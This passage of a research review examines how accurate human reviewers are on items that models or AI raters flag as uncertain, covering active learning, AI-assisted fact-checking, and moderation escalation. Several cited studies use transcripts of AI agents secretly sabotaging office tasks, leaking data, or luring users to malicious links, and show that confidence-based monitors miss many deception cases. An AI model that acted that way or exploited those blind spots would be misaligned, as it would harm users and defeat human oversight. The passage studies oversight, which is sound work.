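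The same pattern held for the students. The models' disagreement, measured in the same way, averaged about 0.08 on texts where all three students agreed and about 0.24 where they disagreed. Nakamura and colleagues deliberately avoid calling any of the labels correct, so their results show that selecting texts on which models disagree tends to select texts on which people disagree, but they don't show how accurate people are on those texts. They attribute the pattern to people and models struggling with the same ambiguous texts and unclear instructions. If they are right, some of these items have no correct label for a reviewer to find.

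Reviewers' accuracy is even harder to measure when they can see the model's label. In an experiment with 410 annotators, *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) found that people who saw a language model's suggestions worked no faster but felt more confident, and their labels moved towards the model's. Models then scored far higher against these labels than against labels from people working alone. If a reviewer confirms 87% of a model's doubtful answers, we can't tell from that rate how many of them the reviewer would have reached independently.

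Hiding the model's answer avoids this problem but may take more time. In a trial with two annotators, *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025) found that labelling emotions in text without the model's answers took about 50% longer than correcting those answers. The researchers went back to showing the answers because agreement had dropped only slightly without them. That is a weak reason, since seeing the answers may have raised agreement.

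### What the errors do to the model

If annotators are right on 95% of random comments and 70% of uncertain ones, they will mislabel 25 comments in a training set of 500 random ones and 150 in a set of 500 uncertain ones. Many of the 25 errors will be on fairly clear cases, where correct labels on similar comments outweigh them. All 150 errors in the uncertain set will be close to the decision boundary, where a few labels can change the model's answer.

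The effect of annotators' errors on a model depends on whether the errors lean in one direction. If annotators wrongly label harmless comments toxic about as often as the reverse, the errors partly cancel, and the main effect is that the model needs more labels to find the boundary. If they tend to label doubtful comments harmless, the model learns to do the same, and more labels from the same people won't correct it.

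There is little direct evidence that labelling errors on uncertain items make the trained model worse. In the Stack Overflow project, the classifiers' accuracy fell slightly as the researchers added more rounds of borderline posts. But Borg and colleagues tested the classifiers on a held-back part of the labelled posts, which also contained more borderline posts with unreliable labels after each round. The classifiers may have seemed to get worse only because the test got harder. For the animal photographs, a model trained on true labels was right 89.0% of the time, compared with 80.3% for one trained on the majority vote of about five annotators. That difference is large, but it comes from errors across the whole dataset rather than errors concentrated in uncertain items.

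Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, compared active learning with random selection on German TikTok comments, some of them hostile to immigrants. None of the four active learning methods they tested reliably beat random selection. The result was the same when a language model supplied the labels, which suggests that noisy human labels were not the reason. The researchers attributed the result mainly to an earlier filtering step, which had already limited the pool to comments about immigration.

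Their study also suggests that the source of the labels can weaken later review. Classifiers trained on a language model's labels were more confident when they were wrong than those trained on human labels. With human labels, between 2% and 14% of a classifier's errors had a confidence above 0.9, compared with 11% to 30% with labels from GPT-5.2 and 21% to 39% with labels from Qwen3.5, an open-weight model. If the organisation then defers only low-confidence comments, fewer of these errors will reach a moderator. *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (2026) reports an extreme case, in which a model labelled texts for empathy with a confidence of at least 0.9 on 78% of items, but only 38% of those confident labels were correct. Reviewers who checked only the less confident labels would have missed most of the mistakes.

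### Repeated labels and adjudication

The usual answer to unreliable annotators is to ask several of them and take the majority vote. The animal photographs give an idea of what this buys. Hakimi and colleagues paid $416 for human labels on 5,000 comments, and because some comments went to three or six people, this works out at about five cents per judgement. If the photographs had cost the same, the accuracies that Herde and colleagues report would have had these prices:

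| Votes per photograph | Majority vote correct | Cost per photograph |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67.5% | $0.05 |
| 2 | 67.1% | $0.10 |
| About 3 | 73.7% | $0.15 |
| About 5 | 80.7% | $0.25 |

Going from one vote to five costs 20 cents more per photograph and corrects about 13 labels in every hundred, or roughly $1.50 per corrected label. Adding only a second vote does not improve accuracy, because there is no majority when two people disagree.

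A second vote shows which items are in dispute, and a more senior person can then decide those. The cost of this process, called adjudication, depends on how often annotators disagree. Suppose two votes cost 10 cents in total and an expert decision costs a dollar. If two annotators disagree on 10% of ordinary items, the average cost is 20 cents per item. If they disagree on 44%, as the pairs did on the Stack Overflow posts, it is 54 cents. Active learning and low-confidence routing both fill the queue with items that annotators often disagree on, so a budget based on a random pilot sample will be too small.

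Adjudication can also take more than one expert. In the astronomy project, the two students settled their conflicts in the presence of a senior astronomer and a computational linguist. Yi (2026), in *Double Triangle Annotation*, built a second check into the transcription of a French medical directory from 1887. Two pairs of language models read a page of 380 fields, and a different person settled the conflicts within each pair. One of these two people accidentally left a whole entry blank, losing text that the models had partly read correctly. A final reviewer then compared the two versions and changed 16 fields (4.2%). The word error rate had been 3.0% in one version and 0.8% in the other, and it fell to 0.3% after the changes. The final reviewer had also produced the better version, so this wasn't a fully independent check.

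When annotators are working from different definitions, fixing the instructions may be cheaper than paying for more votes. Nakamura and colleagues rewrote the guidelines for one of their tasks with clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases, and agreement among the three students rose from an alpha of about 0.27 to 0.64. The students were the researchers themselves and were relabelling the same texts, so practice may explain part of the rise. Another option is to model annotators' different answers instead of forcing a single one. Wang and Plank (2023), in *ACTOR*, trained a model to predict each annotator's labels separately. With active learning, it performed about as well as training on all the labels while using up to 70% less of the annotation budget.

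## Human accuracy on AI outputs that an AI rater is unsure about

Developers increasingly use one AI model, called an AI rater, to check what another model has written or done. The AI rater can check every output, and people can review the ones it is unsure about.

Rishub Jain led or co-led three studies of how accurate people are on such outputs. At Google DeepMind, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, had people check sentences from the company's Gemini chatbot. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu and colleagues tried the same approach on nine sets of questions, from logic puzzles to transcripts of possibly deceptive AI assistants. Shi and colleagues then collected judgements on eight sets of questions related to AI safety. All the raters came from Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay, and the researchers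 did not look for experts in the subjects. The human accuracies in this table are for the most common answer among several raters who had no help from the AI:

| | Jain and colleagues | Xu and colleagues | Shi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | October 2025 | May 2026 | October 2026 |
| Cases | 1,918 sentences | 1,886 questions, 952 of them in the main test | 3,957 questions |
| AI | A version of Gemini 1.5 Pro | GPT-5-mini | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
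| Raters without AI help | 475 | 420 | 416 in all, with and without help |
| Hard cases | 280 on which the AI's confidence was lowest | 122 on which the AI's confidence was lowest for that type of question | About 1,370 that the AI got wrong |
| People, all cases | 80.6% | 49.9% | 62.5% |
| People, hard cases | 71.3% | 35.2% | 36.7% |
| AI, all cases | 87.7% | 68.9% | 65.3% |
| AI, hard cases | 60.5% | 37.7% | 0% by definition |
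| Best result from dividing the cases | 89.3% | 69.3% | 68.0%, on test questions where the AI alone scored 67.0% |

### Sentences from a chatbot

The 1,918 sentences came from replies that Gemini gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. A typical one, from a reply about green lakes, states that certain nutrients act as fertiliser for algae. Three trained fact-checkers labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and their majority verdict became the reference label.

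The researchers trained the AI rater to split a sentence into separate claims, search the web, quote the most useful evidence, explain its reasoning and give a verdict. They ran it 50 times on every sentence and threw out the runs with formatting errors. They took the most common verdict among the remaining runs (33 on average) as the AI's answer and measured its confidence as the share of those runs that gave that verdict. Since there were only two possible verdicts, confidence could not fall below 0.5.

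In the first experiment, people did their own online research and gave each sentence about 5.5 ratings. Individual ratings were right 75.1% of the time and majority votes 80.6%, both well below the AI. (The paper's appendix gives 84.7% for the majority votes and does not explain the difference.)

Jain and colleagues then deferred the 15% of sentences on which the AI's confidence was 0.62 or lower. The majority vote was about 9 points less accurate on these sentences than on the full set, or 13 points if the appendix is right. The AI's accuracy fell by 27 points, which made the human majority vote more accurate than the AI's ratings. Using the human answers for these sentences and the AI's for the rest raised overall accuracy from 87.7% to 89.3%, exactly as the system-accuracy formula predicts.

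The gain is about 30 more correct verdicts. The published figures imply that, on the 1,638 sentences the AI kept, the AI was right on 92% and the majority vote on 82%, so sending people many more sentences would have made the results worse.

The researchers picked the 0.62 threshold because it gave close to the best accuracy on these same sentences. A threshold chosen that way usually does somewhat less well on new data. But the result probably isn't just due to that choice, because a range of thresholds below 0.74 beat the AI alone, and 0.62 worked again with a later round of human ratings.

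### A wider range of questions

Xu and colleagues had GPT-5-mini answer each question 20 times and state its confidence. They also collected answers to each question from at least three people. The nine question sets included long-story comprehension, graduate-level science and facts that take several web searches to find. The researchers left one set out of the deferral analysis because the model got 98.3% of it right, which left people almost nothing to correct. They used 40% of the remaining questions to fit the deferral rules and tested the rules on the other 952.

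Human accuracy was about 15 percentage points lower on the low-confidence questions than overall. Individual raters fell from 43.5% to 28.4%, and majority votes fell from 49.9% to 35.2%. The 28.4% in the paper's abstract is for individual raters, so comparing it with the overall 49.9% for majority votes overstates the drop.

On these 122 questions, people were no more accurate than the AI, which got 37.7% right. Replacing the AI's answers with a human majority vote would have given three fewer correct answers, and replacing each with one person's answer would have given about 11 fewer.

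Some of the fall comes from how the researchers built the subset. They took the 10% of questions with the lowest AI confidence from each task set, but 20% from BIG-Bench, a collection of reasoning puzzles. BIG-Bench questions therefore made up 38% of the subset but only 24% of the full test. They were hard for people in general, and majority votes were right on only 29.7% of them. If people had kept their usual accuracy within each task set, the change in mix alone would have lowered the majority vote from 49.9% to about 45%, and individuals from 43.5% to 39%. This accounts for roughly a third of the fall. The other 10 points or so are a selection effect in the stricter sense, because people did worse on the questions within each task set where AI confidence was lowest.

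A single threshold for all the questions would have produced another mix, probably with more questions from the sets on which the model was unsure throughout, such as Humanity's Last Exam. People scored only 12.5% on that set, which consists of expert-level academic questions.

On SHADE-Arena, people did worse than a constant guess even before any deferral. This task set contains transcripts of AI agents carrying out office tasks, some of which also secretly sabotage something. The labels marked 71 of the 106 transcripts as deceptive, so calling every one suspicious would have been right on about 67%. Human majority votes were right on 42.2% and the AI on 57.8%. The labels are themselves doubtful because they count an agent that tried sabotage and failed as honest. Shi and colleagues, who used the same transcripts, describe one on which raters seemed to have trusted a wrong AI verdict, but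 a closer reading showed that the agent had indeed leaked data.

### Wrong is different from unsure

Shi and colleagues report that people were 36.7% accurate on the questions that Sonnet got wrong. A real deferral rule instead picks the questions on which the AI seems unsure, which include many that it answered correctly and leave out its confident errors.

Confident errors were common in one of the safety tasks, which asked whether a household robot should carry out an instruction or refuse it. The researchers ran Sonnet five times on each question. On 39 unsafe instructions that people correctly rejected, all five runs gave the same wrong answer. A rule that measures confidence by agreement between runs would never send these to a person.

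Low agreement between Sonnet's runs was not a reliable sign that people would do better, either. Among the questions on which no more than three of Sonnet's five answers matched, only people were right on 33 of the cultural knowledge questions and only Sonnet was right on 17. For the reasoning puzzles in this group, the counts were 11 for people and 17 for Sonnet.

For these reasons, 36.7% is too low an estimate of people's accuracy on a real deferred set. People were right on about 76% of the questions that Sonnet got right, as calculated in an earlier section. If Sonnet were right on half of a deferred set, people would score about 56%, assuming that their accuracy depends only on whether Sonnet was right.

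### Majority votes among raters

The raters in these studies were much more accurate as a group than alone, so measured "human accuracy" can depend as much on the number of votes as on the difficulty of the cases. If five people are each right 75% of the time and make independent errors, their majority vote is right about 90% of the time. In Jain and colleagues' first experiment, which had a similar number of ratings per sentence, the vote was right only 80.6% of the time, probably because people tended to get the same sentences wrong.

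A majority vote on a yes-or-no question improves accuracy when most raters would get the answer right and reduces it when most would get it wrong. Deferred sets tend to contain more questions that most raters get wrong. On the SHADE-Arena transcripts that Xu and colleagues used, individuals were right 43.8% of the time and majority votes 42.2%.

Voting can work differently on open questions, because people who are right agree while people who are wrong often give different answers. Two correct raters out of three always win the vote, and two correct raters in a larger group win if no two of the others agree. In Shi and colleagues' published test data, voting raised accuracy from 71.2% to 80.4% on factual questions with open answers. On questions about whether an AI had been deceptive, accuracy rose only from 45.8% to 46.9%.

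Voting also takes reviewer time. Reviewers gave roughly 1,540 ratings on the 280 deferred sentences to produce 30 more correct verdicts. At the first experiment's average pace of 25 ratings an hour, that is about two hours of work per extra correct verdict. Unassisted individuals in the next experiment were right on 67.3% of the same sentences. At that accuracy, one rating per sentence would have produced about 19 more correct verdicts from 280 ratings, or well under an hour of work for each one. The extra votes helped, but they added far fewer correct verdicts per hour than the first rating.

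Unequal numbers of votes can also distort a comparison. Shi and colleagues found that ratings from an earlier project had ended up in their unassisted group. On one task set, this gave unassisted panels about seven votes per question, while panels with AI help had about three. The unassisted panels were more accurate only because they were larger, which reversed the apparent effect of the AI's help. The researchers removed the old ratings before the analysis.

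### What happens when reviewers see the AI's work

An AI rater that defers a case usually has an answer, even if a doubtful one, and may have found useful sources. Reviewers could save time by starting from this material, but they might also copy the AI's mistakes. Jain and colleagues count people as over-relying on the AI if they do worse with its help than without it on the cases it gets wrong.

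The second experiment compared ten groups of about 72 people each. One group worked alone. Another saw only the AI's web searches and their results, and a third also saw the quotations that the AI had selected as evidence. Six more groups saw different combinations of the AI's reasoning, its verdict and its confidence score. The last group saw a "debate", in which the AI argued both that the sentence was accurate and that it was inaccurate.

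Evidence without a verdict was the only kind of help that clearly improved accuracy on the 280 low-confidence sentences. These are the figures for individual raters:

| What raters saw | All 280 sentences | Sentences the AI got right | Sentences the AI got wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and selected evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | 86% | About 45% (implied by the other figures) |

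Raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict were about 15 points more accurate where the AI was right and about 16 points less accurate where it was wrong. On ordinary sentences, this would be a large net gain, because the AI was right on 87.7% of them. But the AI was wrong on two out of five deferred sentences, so the losses cancelled most of the gains.

Adding a confidence score did not protect people from the AI's mistakes. Raters who saw only a verdict did slightly worse on the sentences that the AI got wrong, but the difference could have been chance. For raters who saw a verdict and a score, the fall was statistically significant. This is odd at first sight, since the scores on these sentences were low and fairly well calibrated. But a score of 60% still means that the verdict is more likely to be right than wrong. A rater who follows the verdict for that reason will be right about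 60% of the time, which is less than the 67.3% that raters managed on their own. To use the score well, raters would also have to know how accurate they themselves were on such sentences. (Whether people judge a case differently because they know that an AI deferred it is a separate question.)

Quotations from web pages can be useful even when the AI has drawn the wrong conclusion from them, which may be why evidence alone worked better. Showing raters only a list of search results made no difference to accuracy, although these raters took the longest over each sentence. Accuracy was slightly lower with the debate, at 64.9%, but this difference could also be due to chance. The experiment was not a strong test of debate, because the researchers had not trained the model to argue for both sides and raters had to read twice as much text as in any other group.

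The instructions repeatedly warned raters that the AI could be wrong, but neither the warnings nor a bonus solved the problem. In a separate test, Jain and colleagues doubled the hourly pay of raters who got at least 80% of their answers right. Raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts still did much worse on the cases it got wrong than people who worked alone for the same bonus.

### How practice removed the benefit

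To test how evidence would affect the whole system's accuracy, the researchers repeated that condition with 264 people and collected enough ratings for majority votes. The majority votes were right on 84.5% of the deferred sentences. Replacing the unassisted answers with these votes raised the whole system's accuracy from 89.3% to 91.3%.

Some of these two points may come from practice rather than the evidence. Anyone who had taken part in the earlier experiments could join this one, so many raters may have had practice that those in the first experiment lacked. A third round of experiments suggests that practice mattered a great deal. By then, people who worked alone were right on 82.7% of all sentences, up from 75.1%, and on 74.1% of the deferred ones, up from 67.3%. Deferring to their majority vote gave a system accuracy of 90.3%, compared with 90.5% with evidence, a difference too small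 to mean much.

Practised raters could presumably find good sources without help. Seeing the AI's conclusions now also made them less accurate. Individual raters who saw its full output, including the verdict and confidence score, were right on 70.0% of the deferred sentences, about four percentage points lower than those who worked alone. The AI had not become less accurate, but raters were giving up better judgements of their own to follow it.

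Practice barely changed the selection effect. In the third round, individuals were still 8.6 points less accurate on the deferred sentences than on the full set, about the same as the gap between the two earlier experiments. Training reviewers may therefore raise their accuracy on hard cases without bringing it closer to their usual accuracy.

### Candidate answers and smaller tasks

Xu and colleagues showed people GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers, with a short explanation of each. Individual accuracy on the low-confidence questions rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, almost the same as the AI's own 37.7%. Most of the rise came from questions the AI had got right, where people's accuracy rose from 43.5% to 60.9%. On the questions it had got wrong, their accuracy rose from 19.3% to 24.6%, which could be chance.

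The researchers call this over-reliance, although it wasn't by the stricter test, because people did no worse on the AI's errors than they had alone. More worryingly, when the AI's answer was wrong, people still adopted its suggestion 61% of the time, and they were right in only 22% of those cases, compared with 28.9% when they rejected it. Those who rejected suggestions may have already known more about the question. People also seemed to give too much weight to the first answer on the list, even when the second was correct.

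To address some of these problems, Shi and colleagues offered raters three candidate answers in random order and hid the AI's confidence. Overall accuracy barely changed, from 62.5% to 61.7%, but on the questions Sonnet had got wrong it fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. When Sonnet's top answer was wrong and another on the list was right, only 11% of raters who picked an answer from the list chose the right one on questions about deception, and 16% on questions about which of two replies a user had preferred.

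In one of the deception questions, an AI trading agent bought shares after repeated insider tips and then mentioned the tips in a report to its manager. The reference label was "not deceptive" because the report disclosed the tips. Three people working without assistance all agreed with the label. Three others saw candidate answers, and all chose one arguing that the report was an attempt to hide the real basis for the trade, though they were less confident than the first three. Sonnet's confidence on this question was low enough for a deferral rule to send it to a person, so whether the system got it right would have depended on whether that person saw the candidate answers.

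The size of the drop may be different with better tools, because the assistant had no web search. On factual questions that require a search, accuracy fell by 26 points when people saw the assistant's suggestions. The researchers also ran the assisted and unassisted conditions as separate studies and had no record of random assignment, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

A different approach is to give people only the parts of a problem that the AI can't do. Xu and colleagues tested a version in which GPT-5-mini split each question into about nine smaller ones, answered those on which its confidence was at least 0.8, passed the others to a person and combined the results. This suits questions that require several separate facts. On one set of such questions, the method was 55% accurate on the low-confidence ones, compared with 45% for people alone and 30% for the AI. Each figure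 is based on only 20 questions.

The method got all 17 low-confidence questions about deception wrong. In one transcript, an AI tutor was trying to get a user to click a malicious link during a conversation about gardening. GPT-5-mini divided the conversation into ten questions about topics like weeds and ground cover. None was about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously, so a person could have answered all ten correctly without considering it.

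Shi and colleagues revised the method to make the AI state the overall goal and explain how each part related to it. Overall accuracy rose to 64.5%, but accuracy on the questions that the AI (here Gemini 3 Flash) had got wrong fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. On the cultural questions, the AI had already filled in 96% of the parts, so people mostly reviewed its answers.

### Why deferral helped in one study and barely in the others

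Deferral is useful only if the AI's errors are concentrated among its low-confidence outputs. In the fact-checking study, the deferred 15% of sentences contained about 47% of the AI's mistakes. In the study by Xu and colleagues, the low-confidence 13% of questions contained about 26% of the AI's mistakes.

On the three sets of transcripts about deception, where a link between confidence and errors would have been most useful for safety, GPT-5-mini was as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones. Shi and colleagues found a similar problem with deception and unsafe actions. Three of their routing methods, one based on agreement between runs and two on the content of the question, all missed the same cases, which made up about 59% of those in which a person could have corrected the AI. On the other task sets, the share that all three missed was only 3% to 4%.

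Finding the AI's errors is not enough, however, because people also have to be able to correct them. The three studies differ greatly in this respect:

| | People's accuracy where the AI was right | People's accuracy where the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues, individuals on low-confidence sentences | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Xu and colleagues, individuals on low-confidence questions | 43.5% | 19.3% |
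| Shi and colleagues, votes of three people on all questions | About 76% | 36.7% |

People who checked Gemini's sentences were nearly as good on the AI's errors as on its correct verdicts. The form of the task helped them, because when there are only two possible verdicts and the AI's is wrong, anyone who disagrees with it is right. Many of the questions Xu and colleagues used had several options or none, so a person could see that the AI was wrong and still not know the answer. This explanation doesn't work as well for the safety questions, many of which also had only two possible answers. On those questions, a score below 50% on the AI's errors means most people made the same mistake as the AI.

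Xu and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle is routing (sending people the right cases) rather than people's accuracy. Their results support this only in part. A perfect rule for choosing between the AI and the majority vote on each of the 122 low-confidence questions would have got 19 more right than the AI alone, so better routing would have helped. But GPT-5-mini was wrong on 62% of these questions, twice its usual error rate, so selecting questions by its low confidence had already produced a set with many errors to correct. If people had corrected these errors as often as the fact-checking raters did, deferring all 122 questions would have raised accuracy on them from 38% to about 55%.

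The best routing rule in that study produced about four more correct answers on 952 questions than the AI did alone. The researchers estimate that a study of this size had about a 5% chance of detecting an effect that small.

The results on safety questions were slightly better when Shi and colleagues pooled all their test questions. Dividing the questions between Sonnet and unassisted people raised accuracy from 67.0% to 68.0%, while a perfect choice between the two would have reached 79.1%. Much of the benefit came on factual questions, where accuracy rose from 81.2% to 86.2% even though people alone scored 80.4%. On most other task sets, dividing the questions gained little or nothing over using the better of the two, which is why the average over all combinations was slightly negative. With Gemini as the AI, one deferral rule learned from the training data sent people only 54 of 3,163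 questions, and another sent them none.

All of these results come from lay raters. A chemist would presumably do much better than the average Prolific user on graduate-level chemistry, and might correct errors that the AI and lay people share, but none of the three studies tested this. The fact-checking study employed trained fact-checkers but used their verdicts as the reference labels, so it can't show how often they were wrong on the hardest sentences. Its closest evidence on expertise comes from raters who had more practice. With the same AI and threshold, deferring to them raised the system's accuracy by 2.6 points, compared with 1.6 points for the people in the first experiment.

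## Moderators' decisions on disputed and escalated posts

Online platforms send large numbers of posts to human moderators, but there is little public evidence of how accurate those moderators are. Researchers can check a verdict on a factual claim against sources, but whether a joke counts as harassment depends on how people interpret the joke and the rule. The label used to judge a moderator's accuracy in such cases is therefore usually another person's decision.

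### What reaches a moderator

A moderator's queue contains posts that users have reported and posts that software has neither removed nor left up automatically. Meta also uses language models to take posts out of the queue when it is sure they break no rule, according to EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals*. This gives moderators more time for likely violations but leaves them fewer easy approvals.

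*A Collaborative Content Moderation Framework for Toxicity Detection* (Villate-Castillo, Del Ser and Sanz, 2024) supports this division of work by quoting the media scholar Tarleton Gillespie. He suggested that software might handle most cases and leave the controversial ones to people, because a society has to keep reconsidering its values. His argument is about who should decide, and it would hold even if people were no more accurate than the software.

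The posts left for moderators often require distinctions that classifiers make badly. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026), trained native speakers labeled 540,000 tweets from one day in September 2022. Of the 0.5% that classifiers scored as most hateful, 38% were insulting or profane but did not attack a protected group, so Twitter's policy on hateful conduct allowed them. Other false alarms quoted or mentioned hate speech without endorsing it, or depended on context or unusual spelling. Moderators have to make the same distinctions, which aren't easy for people either. The annotators' agreement was only moderate (a kappa of 0.50, where 1 is perfect).

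Local rules add to the difficulty. Volunteer moderators on Reddit enforce their own rules in each community, or subreddit. *The Gray Area* (Alipour, Phadke and colleagues, 2026) describes keyword filters in political subreddits that removed comments containing "idiot" or "insane", even when users were mocking themselves. Moderators there rarely restored these comments, although moderators elsewhere often reversed the decisions of equally crude filters. The right decision on a comment can therefore depend on where someone posted it, which a model or a new moderator may not know.

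### Disputes between moderators on Reddit

Alipour and colleagues collected five years of moderation logs, ending in November 2022, from 24 subreddits. The logs contain about 4.3 million decisions to approve or remove 3.7 million items. People made 56% of these decisions and bots, such as keyword filters, made the rest. The researchers called a case disputed if at least two moderators, human or automated, made opposite decisions about it.

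The reported share of disputed cases, about one in seven (13.5%), is 578,251 divided by the number of decisions, not the number of items. About 16% of all items were disputed if 578,251 is a count of items, but at most 8% were if it is a count of decisions, because each dispute involves at least two decisions.

The paper reports that a bot took part in 46% of the disputes, but also that 87% of disputes began with a bot and ended with a person. The two figures can't both be true of the same cases, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. When a bot acted first in a dispute, it removed the comment 95% of the time, and a person usually restored it.

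Many of these reversals must have been easy. For example, one filter meant to enforce a ban on transgender topics removed a comment because the word "entrenched" contains "tren". Other disputes depended on what a user intended. Where moderators recorded a usable reason, trolling made up almost 10% of disputed cases and about 5% of the rest. Hate speech, harassment and brigading (users of one subreddit disrupting another) were also more common among disputed cases, while moderators seldom disagreed about formatting rules.

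To compare difficulty, the researchers trained a language model to predict the final decision from the text and gave each case a score:

clarity = log₂ *p*(decision | text) − log₂ *p*(decision)

The first probability is the one the model assigns to the actual decision when given the text, and the second is the one it assigns without the text. If approval and removal are equally common and the text raises the probability of the actual decision from 0.5 to 0.8, the score is 0.68. If the text instead lowers the probability to 0.3, the score is −0.74.

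They also had six language models decide a sample of 24,000 cases, half of them disputed. They gave each model the text, the subreddit's description and its rules. The results below are for Llama 70B, the best of the six. Macro-F1 is the average of a model's F1 scores for approvals and removals, and coin flips would score about 0.5 if the two were equally common.

| Type of case | Clarity of the text | Llama 70B's macro-F1 |
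|---|---|---|
| People only, undisputed | Baseline | 0.61 |
| Bot involved, disputed | Clearer | 0.59 |
| People only, disputed | Less clear | About 0.51 |
| Bot involved, undisputed | Less clear | About 0.51 |

The model was nearly as accurate on disputes that involved a bot as on undisputed human decisions, but on disputes between people it did little better than chance. A moderator's accuracy on a queue may therefore depend on how crude the filter is. A better filter makes fewer obvious mistakes for people to correct, so posts that moderators disagree about make up more of the queue. The logs predate today's language models, so current queues may already contain fewer easy corrections.

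The scores don't directly measure difficulty for people, because moderators could see the rest of the conversation and may have known the user, while the models had only the text and the rules. Almost 40% of the comments were in the log because moderators had put a whole thread under review, and the text of a single comment might not explain such a decision. This could partly explain why undisputed bot decisions also look difficult.

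Alipour and colleagues counted the last decision on each item as correct, so the logs can't show how accurate moderators were. When two people disagree and nobody else reviews the item, this method automatically counts the second person as right and the first as wrong. It also counts every undisputed decision as right, even if nobody checked it.

A moderator's seniority also doesn't show who was right. In 11,587 pairs of opposite decisions by two people, the person who reversed the other had been a moderator for 51 days longer on average. The paper interprets this as experienced moderators correcting less experienced ones. But the gap is small among people whose joining dates span 13 years, and senior moderators may have the last word because others give way to them. Llama 70B agreed with experienced moderators only slightly more often. The published estimates imply that a large difference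 in experience is associated with about 3 percentage points more agreement, while an equally large difference in the clarity of the text is associated with about 12 points more.

The subreddits were also unusual. All had chosen to publish their logs, and most were political or controversial, such as r/conspiracy and r/socialism. The researchers kept only subreddits with at least 250 disputes ending in approval and 250 ending in removal, which would exclude those where moderators rarely disagree.

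### When two posts are equally offensive

In *Humans and AI Respond Similarly to Task Difficulty*, Davidson (2026) varied the difficulty of the decision experimentally, showing 1,854 American adults 15 pairs of invented social media posts each and asking which post in each pair was more likely to break a hate speech policy. Six reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, judged the same pairs. If only one post contained a serious slur, people and models could choose it without considering much else. If both contained the same slur, or neither contained one, they had to weigh details such as the topic, the author and the replies.

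People took about 31% longer on these evenly matched pairs. The models wrote between 51% more (Gemini 2.5 Pro) and 306% more (Qwen 3.5 9B). If moderators slowed down as much on such posts, they would make about 24% fewer decisions an hour.

The length of a model's reasoning correlated only weakly (0.15 to 0.19) with the time one person spent on one pair. Individual response times also depend on factors such as reading speed and distraction. When Davidson averaged the results for each combination of slurs, the correlations rose to between 0.85 and 0.93. A platform could therefore use reasoning length to find kinds of posts that need more review time, but its estimates for individual posts would often be wrong.

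Decision time measures effort rather than accuracy, and a slow decision may be as good as a quick one. The pairs had no correct answers, so the experiment can't measure accuracy, and only one person judged each pair, so it can't show how often people would have agreed with each other. On the 20% of pairs where a model reasoned least, it chose the same post as the person 75% to 95% of the time, depending on the model. On the 20% where it reasoned most, agreement was 51% to 63%, not far above the 50% expected by chance. If a platform deferred that last group, its reviewers would often overrule the model, but these results can't show whether the decisions would be better.

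The participants came from Prolific and were not professional moderators, who would also normally judge one post at a time.

### When a language model should escalate

In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) trained a second model to estimate whether a language model's moderation decisions were right, in order to predict which ones need human review. The second model used the probabilities behind the first model's answer, the first model's stated confidence, and whether it had labeled the evidence or the policy inconclusive. The researchers propose sending posts with unclear evidence to senior reviewers and revising the policy where it has gaps.

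In a test on about 900 decisions by GPT-4o mini, this method escalated 148 cases, while the best of the simpler confidence measures escalated 331. The estimated cost fell from $132 to $38.

No moderator reviewed any of these cases. The cost formula assumes that reviewers catch every error in the escalated posts, and it sets the cost of a review at about 64% of the cost of an uncaught error. Even with perfect reviewers, a review is therefore worth its cost only when the model is more than 64% likely to be wrong. If reviewers got 30% of the escalated posts wrong, the model would have to be more than 94% likely to be wrong. At that point, on a yes-or-no question, the platform could do better by reversing the model's answer without a review.

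The formula also counts the benefit of each caught error twice. It leaves the error's cost out of the total for missed errors, then subtracts that cost again from the cost of review. With each benefit counted once, the published results imply that escalation would have saved little or nothing compared with the $127 cost of trusting the model on every post. The method was still much better than the simpler measures at not escalating decisions the model had got right.

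Wawer and Chudziak (2026), in *Knowing When to Escalate*, try to find posts that people disagree about. They gave one language model five roles, such as preventing harm or defending free expression, and compared the five decisions and the reasons for them. Human disagreement was highest when the decisions were split but the reasons were similar. This pattern could mean that the roles led to the same reading of a post but differed on what to do about it. On 1,000 comments from a hate speech dataset, the method's signal had a correlation of 0.41 with disagreement among annotators, compared with 0.38 for a measure of how different the reasons were alone.

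Wawer and Chudziak acknowledge that they did not test their method with professional moderators. The method would also need a rule for choosing among split decisions, because fewer than four of the five roles agreed on 762 of the 1,000 comments. Villate-Castillo and colleagues had earlier trained a toxicity classifier to also predict annotators' disagreement, and let moderators choose how much disagreement should trigger a review.

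Such rules fill the queue with posts that moderators disagree on, and as with the sarcastic comment discussed earlier, more votes don't establish the right answer. Sending all such posts to one senior moderator might produce more consistent decisions, but they could still be wrong. Alipour and colleagues suggest both panels and experienced moderators for ambiguous posts, but neither their logs nor the escalation studies show which would work better.

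### How much a fixed number of moderators can cover

Tonneau and colleagues also found that 80% of the hateful tweets in their sample were still online five months after posting. Mistakes on difficult posts are unlikely to be the main reason. If they were, tweets that the annotators had confidently labelled hateful should have disappeared more often than doubtful ones. The study found no such pattern, although it could have detected only a large difference.

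To find out whether staffing could explain the result, the researchers simulated a queue. The number of tweets that moderators can decide in a day is

*M* × *r* × *h* / *k*

where *M* is the number of moderators, *r* is how many tweets each reviews per hour, *h* is the length of the working day in hours, and *k* is how many people review each tweet. The main simulation assumed 100 tweets an hour, eight hours and three reviewers per tweet, so 100 moderators could decide about 26,700 tweets a day. They started with tweets that combined a high hate score with many likes, replies and shares in the first ten minutes. (Kivlichan and colleagues, at Google's Jigsaw unit, proposed an accuracy measure for this kind of limited capacity, which matters more for setting the threshold.)

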